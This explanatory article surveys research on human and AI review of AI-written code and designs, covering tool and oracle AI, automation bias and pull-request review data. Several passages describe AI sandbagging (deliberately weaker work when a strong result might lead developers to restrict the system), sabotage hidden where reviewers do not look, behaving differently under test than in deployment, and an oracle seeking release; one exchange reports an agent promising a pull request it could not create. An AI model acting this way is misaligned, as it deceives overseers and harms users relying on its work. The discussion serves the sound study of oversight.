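# Human review of AI-made code, designs and research

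## What it means for AI to produce work that people review and adopt

Much of what AI systems make has no effect on the world until a person accepts it. A language model, a program that generates text and code from written instructions, can draft software, a load calculation, a mathematical proof or a research report. Each of these is an artifact, a piece of finished work that people can inspect before they use it. People adopt an artifact when they start to rely on it, such as when a programmer merges code, an engineer seals a drawing or a scientist cites a result. Review comes before adoption, and its practices developed around human authors.

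*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) had programmers ask a coding agent, an AI system that edits files by itself, for a billing function. The function had to turn a member's charges into a running total and distinguish approved, refunded and cancelled amounts. The agent's draft was complete and passed the automatic checks before handover, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose the fault, and a test with a cancelled charge would miss it. A test with one approved charge and an equal refund would catch it, because the balance should be zero. In a quarter of cases, the participant handed over the function with the fault still in it.

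The laboratory experiment ended there. At a working company, the draft would have arrived as a pull request, a proposed change to a codebase that someone reviews before merging. The failure would have appeared weeks later, when a member who had gotten $40 back found the same $40 on the next bill.

When an agent with direct access to the payment system charges the wrong member, nobody has a chance to stop the mistake before it does harm, but the harm shows at once and the log ties it to the agent. With the billing function, a person can stop the damage before it starts, which is a real advantage. Once the person lets the mistake through, though, the harm may come late and be hard to trace, because the code runs for months, other programmers build on it, and the change history carries the name of the employee who merged it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing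 outputs does not reliably catch the errors agents make, and that people should therefore supervise agents while they run. That approach suits an agent that moves money, but it helps less with a function whose damage begins after the agent has finished.

### The case for an AI that only answers

The hope that human review will make AI safe predates today's systems. Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, expressed it in a critique of the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to take it or ask for another. He called such a system a tool, as opposed to an agent. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. An agent then carries out A, while a tool summarises the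 calculation for the user, including what A is, what it would probably lead to and which other actions score well. Since the tool's instructions do not direct it to bring about a high P, Karnofsky saw no reason to expect trickery from it.

In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) discussed a related idea, the oracle, an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". Unlike Karnofsky's tool, an oracle may have goals, which its builders must carefully confine or shape. In a mailing-list message titled *Re: Passive AI*, Bostrom argued that an oracle could be useful in practice because a wise user could ask early questions to make the later steps safer, and developers might agree to that more readily than to building a safe world-changing AI outright. According to *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), Amodei and colleagues in 2016 saw relatively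 little potential for harm in systems that merely recommend or speak.

Critics replied that adopting a design is itself an act with consequences. In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, the post that carried Karnofsky's argument, one reader granted that a program built to output directions will do nothing else, which is probably fine for driving. But the reader worried about big, complicated plans that people follow without understanding them, and expected most of the benefit of advanced AI to come from such plans. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) describes a hostile version of this problem, in which hard-to-verify answers carry out a scheme the user does not see. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a non-agentic "Scientist AI" as a safer path, concedes that users would still make decisions and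 act based on the system's answers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, worked out what safety would take on the worst assumption, namely that the oracle is looking for an answer that gets it released. Their counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. With a small probability an event E hides the output o. An automatic system then waits for the true value F of the quantity in question and pays

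R = I_E · S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if E happens and 0 otherwise, and S is a scoring rule whose expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. In every other case the reward is zero and people read the answer, so the oracle gains nothing by slanting it. This works for a share price. It is awkward for an artifact. To score an answer about a medical treatment, as Armstrong and O'Rourke note, somebody has to try the treatment in the hidden cases, and a trustworthy trial is just what a reviewer would want in the first place. Their other design limits the oracle to a list of answers known to be safe, such as yes and no. A thousand lines of code cannot come off such a list.

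Karnofsky's argument therefore moves the burden to the user rather than removing it. A route on a map is short, the driver knows the roads, and a wrong turn wastes only ten minutes. For a billing function or a reactor component, human review is only as useful as the reviewer's ability to tell good work from bad. Karnofsky also allowed that a tool might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, so he never claimed to have solved the problem of honest error. *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* sums up a commercial objection from the essayist Gwern, who held that AIs confined to computation in support of humans will be less intelligent and less efficient. In practice, coding agents combine features of both. They plan and edit on their own, but their output often waits for somebody to merge it, so at the point of adoption they are something like tools.

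### Error, sandbagging and sabotage

A subtle error is a mistake that changes the result but leaves the work looking sound to a competent reader. Sandbagging is deliberately doing worse than one can while appearing to try. Sabotage is deliberately making work fail or mislead, and sandbagging is its mildest form.

Reviewers catch far fewer errors when the errors aren't apparent on the surface. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse-gas figures against tables from company reports. The screen attributed the figures to an AI, but the researchers had written them to control the errors. Participants corrected 82 percent of digit errors and about 77 percent of values taken from the wrong year or emissions category. They corrected 31 percent of the errors that required understanding the task's rules, which appeared at the bottom of every screen.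 The participants were crowdworkers. Specialists would presumably do better, but they also review harder material.

The missing refunds could have at least three explanations, and the code would be identical in each. The model may have treated "refunded" and "cancelled" as two words for an entry that no longer counts and skipped both, which would be a subtle error. It may write the refund logic correctly in ordinary use but turn in a weaker version when a strong result might lead its developers to restrict it, which would be sandbagging. Or it may have left the refunds out so that the company would overcharge its customers, which would be sabotage in the full sense. A failure counts as "deliberate" here if the system can do the task and its output gets worse because of what the failure would bring about. The word need not imply anything about a machine's inner life.

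Dissanayake and colleagues had planted the fault, so by these definitions the function was human sabotage. No participant could have learned that from the code. A single draft gives a reviewer only one data point, and intent shows, if at all, in a pattern across many pieces of work. That pattern includes whether the system gets refunds right on ten other attempts, and whether the fault disappears when nothing is at stake.

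In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents with opposing personas analyzed data to answer the same research questions and reached opposing conclusions. Reviewers with PhD-level statistical training then rated 40 of the analyses, three reviewers to each, without knowing the persona or that an AI had done the work. For 31 of the 40, two of the three reviewers found no major methodological error. An AI reviewer passed both personas' work at similar rates. In both reviews, the opposing conclusions did not appear to come from methodological mistakes.

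The member is overcharged whether the cause was a subtle error or sabotage, but the company has to respond very differently to each. After an error, a programmer corrects the line and adds a test for refunds. After sabotage, everything else the system has written is suspect, and more review of the same kind may miss other faults, because a capable saboteur would put them where reviewers do not look. Experiments that vary AI systems' incentives can test how readily they sabotage their work.

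Even a reviewer with no worries about intent has to do both verification, which is checking that work meets its stated specification, and validation, which is checking that the specification is right for the real need. The missing refunds are a matter for verification, because the brief distinguished refunds and the function ignored them. If the brief had never mentioned disputed charges, a function that followed it exactly would pass verification and still produce wrong bills. Göpfert, Weinand and colleagues (2025), in *Risks of AI-driven product development and strategies for their mitigation*, expect similar problems in engineering, because AI systems may not consider requirements that seem obvious to people and are hard to put into words. Formal proof has the same limit, since a computer can check every step and still establish only the statement that somebody wrote down.

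Both jobs go better with an independent check, one that reaches the result by another route and does not share the author's assumptions, such as working out one member's balance by hand from the bank records. An agent's tests of its own function are mostly not independent, because if it mistook refunds for cancellations when it wrote the code, it may well do so again when it writes the tests. One participant in the billing study ran tests that the agent had generated, which may add very little even though it looks careful.

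### What review assumes about an author

Reviewers usually read some parts of a work closely, skim others, and rely on five assumptions about the author: that the work takes effort, which limits how much of it there is; that polish shows care; that the author can explain the work; that the author bears the consequences if it fails; and that the author's past work predicts future work. These assumptions are only roughly true of people, and all five can be false when the author is an AI.

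The effort of producing work used to limit how much of it people had to review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. From early 2024 to mid-2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183 percent, while human reviewers' comments per thousand lines declined. The decline suggests that reviewers are paying less attention to the code, but comments are only a proxy for attention, and reviewers may have less to remark on in code that is longer but more routine.

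Polished presentation is now a much weaker sign of sound work because it no longer takes effort to produce. A person who tidies the notation has usually reread the argument in the process, whereas a language model produces tidy notation whether or not the argument holds. Reviewers can't easily compensate by identifying which work is AI-generated. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) reports that, without source labels, both experts and laypeople struggle to tell AI-generated academic writing from human writing and often rate the two as comparable.

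A reviewer who asks a colleague why the refunds are missing may learn something from an embarrassed silence. A model will nearly always give a fluent answer, but that answer may be a plausible justification made up on the spot, with little connection to how the code was written. The person who submitted the code may not be able to explain it either. One participant in the billing study, speaking of the tasks in general, admitted, "I understood the expected output but not all of the implementation."

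A structural engineer who signs a bad calculation can lose their licence, but an AI model faces no comparable penalty, so the consequences fall on whoever passes its work along. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a questionnaire study of AI-generated pull requests, accordingly separates the generated contribution from the human responsible for prompting, validating, submitting or maintaining it. This keeps a person accountable, but that person may know the work no better than the reviewer does. Göpfert and colleagues add that human engineers can criticise or expose unethical work, and that a company that replaces them loses this check.

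Reputation is the hardest of the five to give up because it saves so much time. Someone who has seen ten good drawings from a colleague can reasonably review the eleventh faster, because a person's skill changes slowly. But an AI system can change overnight if the supplier swaps the model behind the same product name. Göpfert and colleagues also expect human oversight to decrease as errors become rarer, which makes it less likely that anyone will spot a particular error. With AI, reviewers can replace reputation with measurement by running the system on a thousand problems with known answers, which would be impractical with a colleague. This works only if the system behaves at work as it did in the test, and a sandbagging or sabotaging system would not.

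### Automation bias

People who review AI output are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than the evidence warrants. The idea comes from aviation research, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the size of the effect appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

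The billing function came from an experiment on this kind of lapse. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people, most of them intermediate Python programmers, each complete six short tasks with the coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail and a comment that exposed the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect that the checks did not catch. The researchers warned everyone in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, and question the agent.

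They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with available results. For 34 of the 43 they failed to fix, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Laziness does not explain this, because in 65 of the 71 cases the participant did more than the compulsory check. In 23 cases the extra work was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or telling the agent to check its work. In 40 cases the participant examined a risk connected to the requirements, and 35 of those efforts produced evidence that exposed the defect. In five cases the participant had that evidence but did not understand it, and in four the participant recognised the defect but failed to repair it.

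The experiment can't show how much of this failure was automation bias, because no group reviewed the same code under a human name. Some of it may be the ordinary difficulty of finding a well-hidden bug. Participants fixed 8 percent of the defects in one task and 75 percent in the billing task, which suggests that difficulty mattered. Beck and colleagues provide more direct evidence of bias. All their participants saw an AI label, and those with a more favourable view of AI accepted more wrong figures. A medical trial described in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* had a cleaner design. It randomly gave 44 physicians either error-free ChatGPT suggestions or suggestions with serious errors inserted. The physicians with the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, although all 44 had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Most of this research uses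 artificial tasks, a criticism that *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) makes of the field as a whole. People may check more carefully when errors would affect their own customers.

Success in the programming study was associated with skill and time spent. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced ones 57 percent, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. They seemed more attentive after a visible failure by the agent, though perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. That last figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

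## Code written by AI agents and reviewed by people

To make a pull request, an author changes files on a branch, a separate copy of the code, and asks the project to accept the changes. When the author is an AI agent, a person usually starts it. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), a maintainer (one of the people who look after a project) assigns GitHub Copilot an open issue, and Copilot writes the change and opens the pull request. Devin, another coding agent, can also explore the code and pick tasks.

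A pull request contains a description and a list of the lines added and removed. Opening it normally triggers continuous integration, a set of automatic checks that build the program and run its tests. Reviewers then read the changed lines, comment on particular ones, and either approve the request or ask for changes. The author revises, the checks run again, and someone with permission merges the branch into the main code. GitHub projects can require an approval before merging, but this is optional, so a developer with the right permission can often merge without one.

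Reviewers should do more than look for bugs. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) sorted review comments from 300 open-source projects by purpose. In about half of their opening comments, human reviewers suggested clearer or tidier code. In others, they pointed out defects, asked for tests, explained a project's conventions or asked why the author had made a choice. Reviewers also have to work out whether the change does what the project needs, which automatic checks can't determine.

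### A refund on day 30

Suppose a shop allows refunds up to and including day 30 after a purchase, so the correct condition is d ≤ 30, where d is the number of days since the purchase. A coding agent misreads the rule as "less than 30 days" and writes d < 30. The two conditions differ only when d = 30. The agent then writes tests for its function based on the same misreading, so its test for day 30 expects a refusal.

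| Check | Agent's code (d < 30) | Correct code (d ≤ 30) |
|---|---|---|
| The program builds | passes | passes |
| Agent's test: refund allowed on day 29 | passes | passes |
| Agent's test: refund refused on day 30 | passes | **fails** |
| Agent's test: refund refused on day 31 | passes | passes |
| Test written from the shop's rule: refund allowed on day 30 | **fails** | passes |
| Rerun of old cases, including a refund that staff granted on day 30 | **fails** | passes |

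If the project runs only the first four checks, the request reaches the reviewer with every check passed. The agent's tests try both outcomes of the condition, so a tool that measures how much of the code the tests run would report full coverage. The tests also make the mistake harder to fix. If a programmer later corrects the line, the agent's day-30 test will fail, and the programmer may well conclude that the correction was wrong.

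A reviewer could catch the fault in a minute by checking the expected answer for day 30 against the shop's policy. Comparing the code with the tests, or with a description such as "adds the 30-day refund window", would not reveal the fault, because the code is consistent with both.

Even an independent check, such as a test written from the rule, depends on how the tester counts days. If the tester counts the day of purchase as day 1, "day 30" means d = 29, and the agent's code passes. If the shop counts the same way, the code was right. Someone has to ask the shop how it counts, which is validation rather than verification.

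One respondent to the survey behind *Who Pays the Review Cost?* described this problem, complaining that AI "frequently hallucinates mock data, tests tautologies, or misses critical edge cases" while the test coverage looks perfect. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) draws on the same survey of 239 practitioners, in which respondents were asked what evidence would be sufficient to approve a request. For requests written by AI, 55.2 percent chose their own reasoning through critical cases, compared with 28.5 percent for requests written by a person. Day 30 is one such critical case, and a person has to look at it closely to reason it through.

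### How many requests people review

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) counted how often people left visible evidence of having looked at AI agents' pull requests. They used AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests from OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. The full dataset has 932,791 pull requests (*Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, 2026), but they studied only the 33,596 from 2,807 repositories with at least 100 GitHub stars.

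Of these requests, 20,621, or 61.4 percent, had no recorded review. Another 7,625 had comments only from AI reviewers, which many projects now run on incoming code. In total, 84 percent had no recorded human review. People reviewed 1,316 requests without AI and 4,034 alongside it. Requests reviewed by both people and AI make up 31.1 percent of all reviewed requests. The paper's running text gives 40.34 percent, which doesn't match its counts.

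Many human-written requests get no review either, so these figures don't show whether people treat agents differently from human authors. Duma and colleagues therefore compared 9,616 agent-written requests with 5,574 human-written ones from the same repositories. The table shows each kind of review as a share of all requests in the column, calculated from their counts.

| Recorded review | Agent-written, all popular repositories | Agent-written, shared repositories | Human-written, shared repositories |
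|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Humans only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Humans and AI | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |

In the shared repositories, 71.1 percent of agent-written requests got some review, against 65.5 percent of human-written ones. People took part in reviewing almost the same share of each, 30.1 percent for agents and 30.8 percent for humans, but an AI reviewer joined them more often on agent-written code. Among the requests that got any review, people alone reviewed 8.1 percent of the agent-written ones and 25.2 percent of the human-written ones.

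When the author was an agent, 25.9 percent of human comments were also instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a formatting failure, compared with 1.6 percent when the author was a person. Most of the remaining comments fell into a category for direct human review, but that category includes "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me) as well as detailed criticism, so even these comments may involve little checking.

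The difference between the first two columns of the table matters as much as the difference between agents and humans. In the shared repositories, 28.9 percent of agent-written requests went unreviewed, which implies about 74 percent in the other repositories. The shared repositories are the better-known ones, because AIDev includes human-written requests only from projects with at least 500 stars. Much of the overall 61.4 percent probably reflects the kind of project in which people use agents, since a one-person project may have nobody else to review the code.

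Duma and colleagues caution that a maintainer can read a change and merge it without writing anything, and they had to count such changes as unreviewed. They may also have missed some written reviews. According to *AIDev* (2026), the dataset has separate tables for 39,122 discussion comments, 28,875 formal verdicts such as approvals, and 19,450 comments on particular lines. The total that Duma and colleagues analyse is exactly 39,122, so their count seems to leave out verdicts and line comments, which are the most typical products of code review.

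The 84 percent figure is probably too high by at least several points. In *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) pooled all three kinds of record for the same 33,596 requests and removed bots and blank entries. They found reviewer feedback on 7,408 requests, or 22 percent, whereas Duma and colleagues counted human participation in 15.9 percent. The 13,781 discarded blank entries presumably include approvals without a comment, so the true share is higher still. Most agent-written requests in this dataset still seem to have no written comment from a person.

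*A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) notes that the data end on August 1, 2025, so they describe agents much weaker than today's and habits that may have changed since.

### Who merges, and how closely people read

The person who merges an agent's work is often the one who asked for it. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) found that the same account submitted and merged 77.5 percent of the merged agent-written pull requests in the AIDev dataset, compared with 57.6 percent of the human-written ones. They warn that this may limit independent oversight. For example, a developer who misunderstands the rule for a refund window may ask an agent to implement it incorrectly, then miss the error when reviewing the code.

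Watanabe and colleagues report that half of the completed Codex requests were closed or merged within about a minute (0.02 hours) of opening. Projects merged 82.6 percent of Codex's requests. For Copilot, the median was 13 hours and the merge rate was 43 percent. Nobody can review a substantial change in a minute, so either the developer read the code in the agent's window before opening the request or nobody read it closely. AIDev doesn't distinguish these two cases, which matters because Codex wrote nearly two thirds of the requests in the popular repositories.

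Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 364 merged pull requests by hand. In 79.1 percent, they found neither feedback that led to a revision nor a correction by a reviewer. In 7.7 percent, the agent made changes that reviewers had asked for, and in another 7.7 percent, reviewers added their own changes. The agents again differed widely, with people visibly shaping 29 of Copilot's 49 merged requests but only 1 of Codex's 167. The difference may reflect the projects more than the quality of the code, since Copilot tends to be used in projects whose maintainers already have a review routine.

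Reviewers say they are harder on AI-written code. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 64.9 percent of respondents initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones, and 61.1 percent required more evidence for them. If some uncertainty remained, 43.9 percent said they would block an AI-written request, compared with 19.4 percent for a human-written one.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated and swapped the labels between participants. Participants looked at labelled code for longer, by up to 60 percent for the more complex passages. The distance their eyes jumped between resting points, which the researchers used as a measure of thoroughness, stayed about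 the same. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers didn't measure whether the labels led anyone to find more of them.

In a larger experiment by Singh and colleagues, as summarised by Rahman and colleagues, 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision. The revisions varied in complexity and were labelled as written by either a human or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect, but greater complexity led developers to accept more incorrect revisions. Automation bias would predict less care under an AI label, and the survey answers would predict more, but neither effect showed up clearly. Keeping changes simple therefore seems more likely to help a project catch faults than labelling them as AI-written.

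### What happens after the merge

A later change may repair a fault that reviewers missed. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for such repairs in projects with at least 500 stars. For each merged request, they searched the next 30 days for another merged request in the same project that was labelled a fix and changed at least one of the same substantive files. Many of these matches would be coincidences, so an AI judge then decided whether the later change repaired the earlier one. A human annotator rechecked a sample and confirmed 90 percent of the repairs the judge had identified in it.

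Over the same period, 3.68 percent of 2,012 agent-written merges needed a verified fix, compared with 2.34 percent of 4,063 human-written ones. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent-written merges (95 percent confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The raw gap is about 13 extra repairs per thousand merges, which is small for any one project but adds up if agents also increase the number of merges.

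Both rates are minimums. Half of the repairs found within 30 days came in the first week, which suggests that the method mostly catches faults that people notice quickly. The refund mistake would stay hidden until a customer asked for money back on exactly day 30, complained about the refusal, and reached someone who traced it to the code, which could easily take longer than a month. The comparison also mixes how often code is wrong with how soon somebody notices. Developers who use agents may repair small faults sooner because repairs take them so little effort.

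The agent that wrote the original code also opened 69.6 percent of the verified fixes to agent-written merges. Humans opened 27.4 percent, and other agents opened the rest. These figures show who submitted the fixes, but not who noticed the problems. Having an agent fix its own code is convenient for a team but gives little protection against a misread rule. For example, an agent that misread how a refund rule applies on day 30 will not find the mistake by rerunning its own tests.

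Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also review studies of what happens to agent-written code later, which have mixed results. Rahman and Shihab found that developers change agent-written code less often than human-written code, but the changes are more often corrections than adaptations to new needs. Liu and colleagues used automatic code analysis to identify problems that agents had introduced, and found that 22.7 percent were still there in the latest version. Sawada and colleagues followed 508 files that agents had created and found that people made 83.2 percent of the recorded changes to them. Agents may do most of the quick repairs and people most of the long-term upkeep, although the studies cover different files and periods.

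Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared merges within the same repository and found no significant link between the time an agent-written request spent under review and later fixes. However, requests that took ten times as many commits (saved sets of changes) to complete had 6.1 times the odds of a verified fix. Many commits before a merge probably indicate a hard task or a confused solution, and may help reviewers decide what to check more carefully.

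### Who pays for the extra work

Reviewing an agent's code takes somewhat more back-and-forth. Zhong and colleagues compared 6,519 review conversations that people began about agent-written code with 116,874 about human-written code. Conversations about human-written code averaged 1.76 comments, and those about agent-written code were 11.8 percent longer on average. In one exchange of 16 turns, a reviewer asked an AI agent to split off part of a change. The agent said it would open a separate pull request, but the reviewer later asked where it was and learned that the agent couldn't create one.

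The growing number of review requests adds more to reviewers' work than the extra fifth of a comment per conversation. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 77.8 percent of respondents reported more requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects, and 57.7 percent called the increase moderate or significant. These are recollections from people who chose to answer a survey on the subject, so they may overstate the change.

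Yoshioka and colleagues found that each additional reviewer comment was associated with 2.7 percent higher odds of merging for human-written pull requests and 2.8 percent lower odds for agent-written ones. A long discussion with a colleague often means that both sides are investing in the change, while one with an agent may mean that the reviewer is repairing the code through comments and eventually gives up.

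Reviewers used to benefit from explaining a mistake to a newcomer, who could become a better contributor. Among the survey respondents who described how their communication had changed, 27.7 percent mentioned a blunter, more transactional tone or less mentoring. Zhong and colleagues' data fit this to some extent, since questions about intent and context made up 31 percent of human reviewers' opening comments on human-written code but 17 percent of those on agent-written code. If reviewers stop asking these questions, they lose one way of discovering that the author had the wrong rule in mind.

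### Is review overwhelmed?

Some maintainers say they receive more AI-written contributions than they can handle. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) compares this to a denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a server with requests. Across 294 widely used projects, the number of pull requests rose after 2025 while the share merged fell, most sharply for one-time contributors. In January 2026 cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended a six-year programme that paid for reports of security flaws. AI-generated submissions had helped reduce the share of valid reports to about 5 percent by July 2025. Handling these submissions mostly meant sorting out false reports rather than reviewing code, but it took up the same limited time that maintainers have for review.

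The falling merge rates may not mean that agents write bad code. In Peralta and colleagues' study of 353 rejected agent-written requests, only 35.7 percent showed a clear failure by the agent, such as a failing test or a reviewer's remark that the change didn't work. Another 31.2 percent ended for workflow reasons: someone had already solved the problem, a newer request had replaced this one, or the request had gone stale. For the remaining 33.1 percent, the researchers could find no reason.

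*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports that projects merged 475 of 567 agent-written pull requests and 516 of 567 human-written ones. Technical shortcomings accounted for 4.4 percent of the 92 agent-written requests that were rejected, or about four requests.

Studies disagree about why agents' pull requests are rejected. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes two of these studies. In one, Ehsani and colleagues traced most rejections to duplicates, failing builds or tests, and reviewers abandoning the request. In the other, the main reason was faults in what the code did. The second study covers only rejected requests with review comments, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Reviewers who comment have often found something wrong with the code, whereas a duplicate can be closed without comment.

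The evidence on rejections shows that agents aren't to blame for all of them, but it doesn't show that reviewers have time to spare, because someone still has to identify duplicates. Reviewers on an overloaded project would also be likely to abandon requests or close them without comment, so some of the requests that Peralta and colleagues couldn't explain may be a sign of overload. The claim that review is overwhelmed is most convincing for popular projects that accept work from strangers. It is much less convincing where a developer merges an agent's request a minute after it opens. Those projects have no visible queue, but they may also have no second person reviewing the code.

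Many projects are responding by making submitters do more of the work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories. Of these, 78 percent allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74 percent required human involvement and 51 percent required disclosure. Individual reviewers in the survey also set conditions: 41.8 percent wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code, and 56.9 percent wanted a clear description before they began. The most common condition, set by 66.5 percent, was that automatic checks or tests pass first, which the faulty refund function would have met.

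## AI systems that review AI-written code

Projects short of human reviewers can install an AI reviewer. CodeRabbit, a commercial product, is the most widely installed on GitHub, with more than 200,000 installations by March 2026, according to Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* How much protection an AI reviewer adds depends on how often its comments are right and on whether it misses the same flaws as the code's author and the other reviewers. The second factor is much harder to observe.

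### What a review agent does

When someone opens a pull request, CodeRabbit copies the repository and maps which parts of the code depend on which. It gathers the output of more than 25 conventional tools, including security scanners and linters, which look for suspicious patterns and poor style. It adds the project's settings, open and past issues, and a record of how developers responded to earlier comments. It can also search the web for a library's documentation. It gives this material to a language model along with the changed lines.

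The agent comments on particular lines, using labels such as "Potential issue", "Refactor suggestion" or "Nitpick". Many comments include replacement code that a developer can commit directly. Zhong and colleagues found that 87.7 percent of agents' opening comments on human-written code pointed out a weakness and proposed a fix without asking a question, compared with 31.3 percent of human reviewers' comments.

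AI reviewers usually comment on pull requests quickly. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, report median waits for a first review ranging from half a minute for Gemini Code Assist to about 18 minutes for Copilot. The reviewing agents usually give no verdict, so someone else has to act on their comments. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, examined 3,109 pull requests from the AIDev dataset and found none that an agent had approved or blocked by itself. The author may revise the code, a maintainer may ask for a revision, or a person may tell the coding agent to address the comments.

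The code, tests and description all agree, so comparing them would not reveal the refund fault on day 30. Whether a review agent would catch it depends mostly on whether the agent receives the shop's policy, perhaps through an issue in the project's tracker.

### How many of the comments are useful

Developers accepted 36.4 percent of the CodeRabbit comments they answered, rejected 56.3 percent and referred 7.3 percent to colleagues for discussion. Lin and colleagues drew these figures from 31,073 comments in 239 projects. They used GPT-5.1 to sort the replies after checking it against their own labels. Of the rejected comments, 58 percent, or about a third of all answered comments, were invalid because they were wrong, redundant or out of scope. Most of the invalid comments were false alarms. In one, CodeRabbit gave a "critical" warning of an endless loop, and the developer explained that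 the server controls when the loop ends. The other 42 percent of the rejected comments were technically sound but unwanted, such as a request for error handling in a prototype.

The acceptance rate rose by about half a percentage point a month between September 2023 and September 2025, so today's agents probably do better. But developers replied to only about 9 percent of the 332,693 comments that CodeRabbit opened in these projects. Developers who didn't reply may have fixed the problem anyway, or they may not have read the comment.

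Zhong and colleagues avoided this difficulty by checking whether projects adopted the suggested code. Projects adopted 16.6 percent of the 88,011 code suggestions from agents, compared with 56.5 percent of the 25,673 from people. This measure slightly understates the agents' usefulness, because a comment can be useful even if the developer discards the suggested code. In a sample of 383 unadopted suggestions, 28.7 percent were incorrect, but in another 24 percent the developer had applied a different fix.

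The effect on merging is less clear. Chowdhury and colleagues found that projects merged 45.2 percent of the 281 requests that only agents had commented on, compared with 68.4 percent of the 1,176 that only people had commented on. They attribute the gap to noisy comments. In 60.2 percent of the 98 agent-only requests that projects closed without merging, fewer than about a third of the comments mentioned a serious or important problem. However, they didn't calculate this share for the merged requests, which may have had equally noisy comments. A simpler explanation is that maintainers don't comment on requests they have no interest in merging.

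*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study, covering 1.02 million reviewed requests in 207 projects. It found that projects often reached decisions faster when agents took part, but no combination of people and AI consistently beat people alone on both speed and quality. The study measured quality by warning signs in the review process, such as a change of more than 500 lines or a reviewer who handles at least half of an author's requests. An agent that comments on everything will automatically trigger the second sign, and the measure doesn't count missed bugs.

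### When AI is both author and reviewer

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found that of 2.83 million agent-written pull requests they identified on public GitHub between January 2024 and April 2026, 248,641 (8.8 percent) had at least one AI review. The quarterly number grew from fewer than 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to more than 80,000 in the third. The same product, usually Copilot, wrote and reviewed the code in 208,145 cases. The researchers could detect only agents that leave a signature, and they couldn't tell whether a person had also reviewed the pull request.

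These data show no sign that products review their own code more leniently. Copilot, Devin and Amazon Q left 58 to 65 percent more comments per request on their own product's code than on code from others, while Codex left about the same number. A few requests with very many comments account for most of the difference, and the requests also differed in size and language. More importantly, a reviewer can leave many comments on a request and still miss a serious fault.

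In a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, 47 percent of respondents said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. The survey was taken by 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, of whom 325 finished it (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). Its sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells a separate reviewer and benefits from the impression that many teams let agents check their own work, although that doesn't make the figure wrong.

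Eighty-two percent of the respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging, but only 14 percent said their organisations had clear, consistently applied standards for these reviews. Asked who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it, 48 percent named the person who requested the change and 14 percent named the person who approved it.

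### Correlated errors

A second reviewer is most valuable when it catches what the first one missed. Correlated errors, where an author and a reviewer, or two reviewers, tend to make mistakes on the same items, reduce this value.

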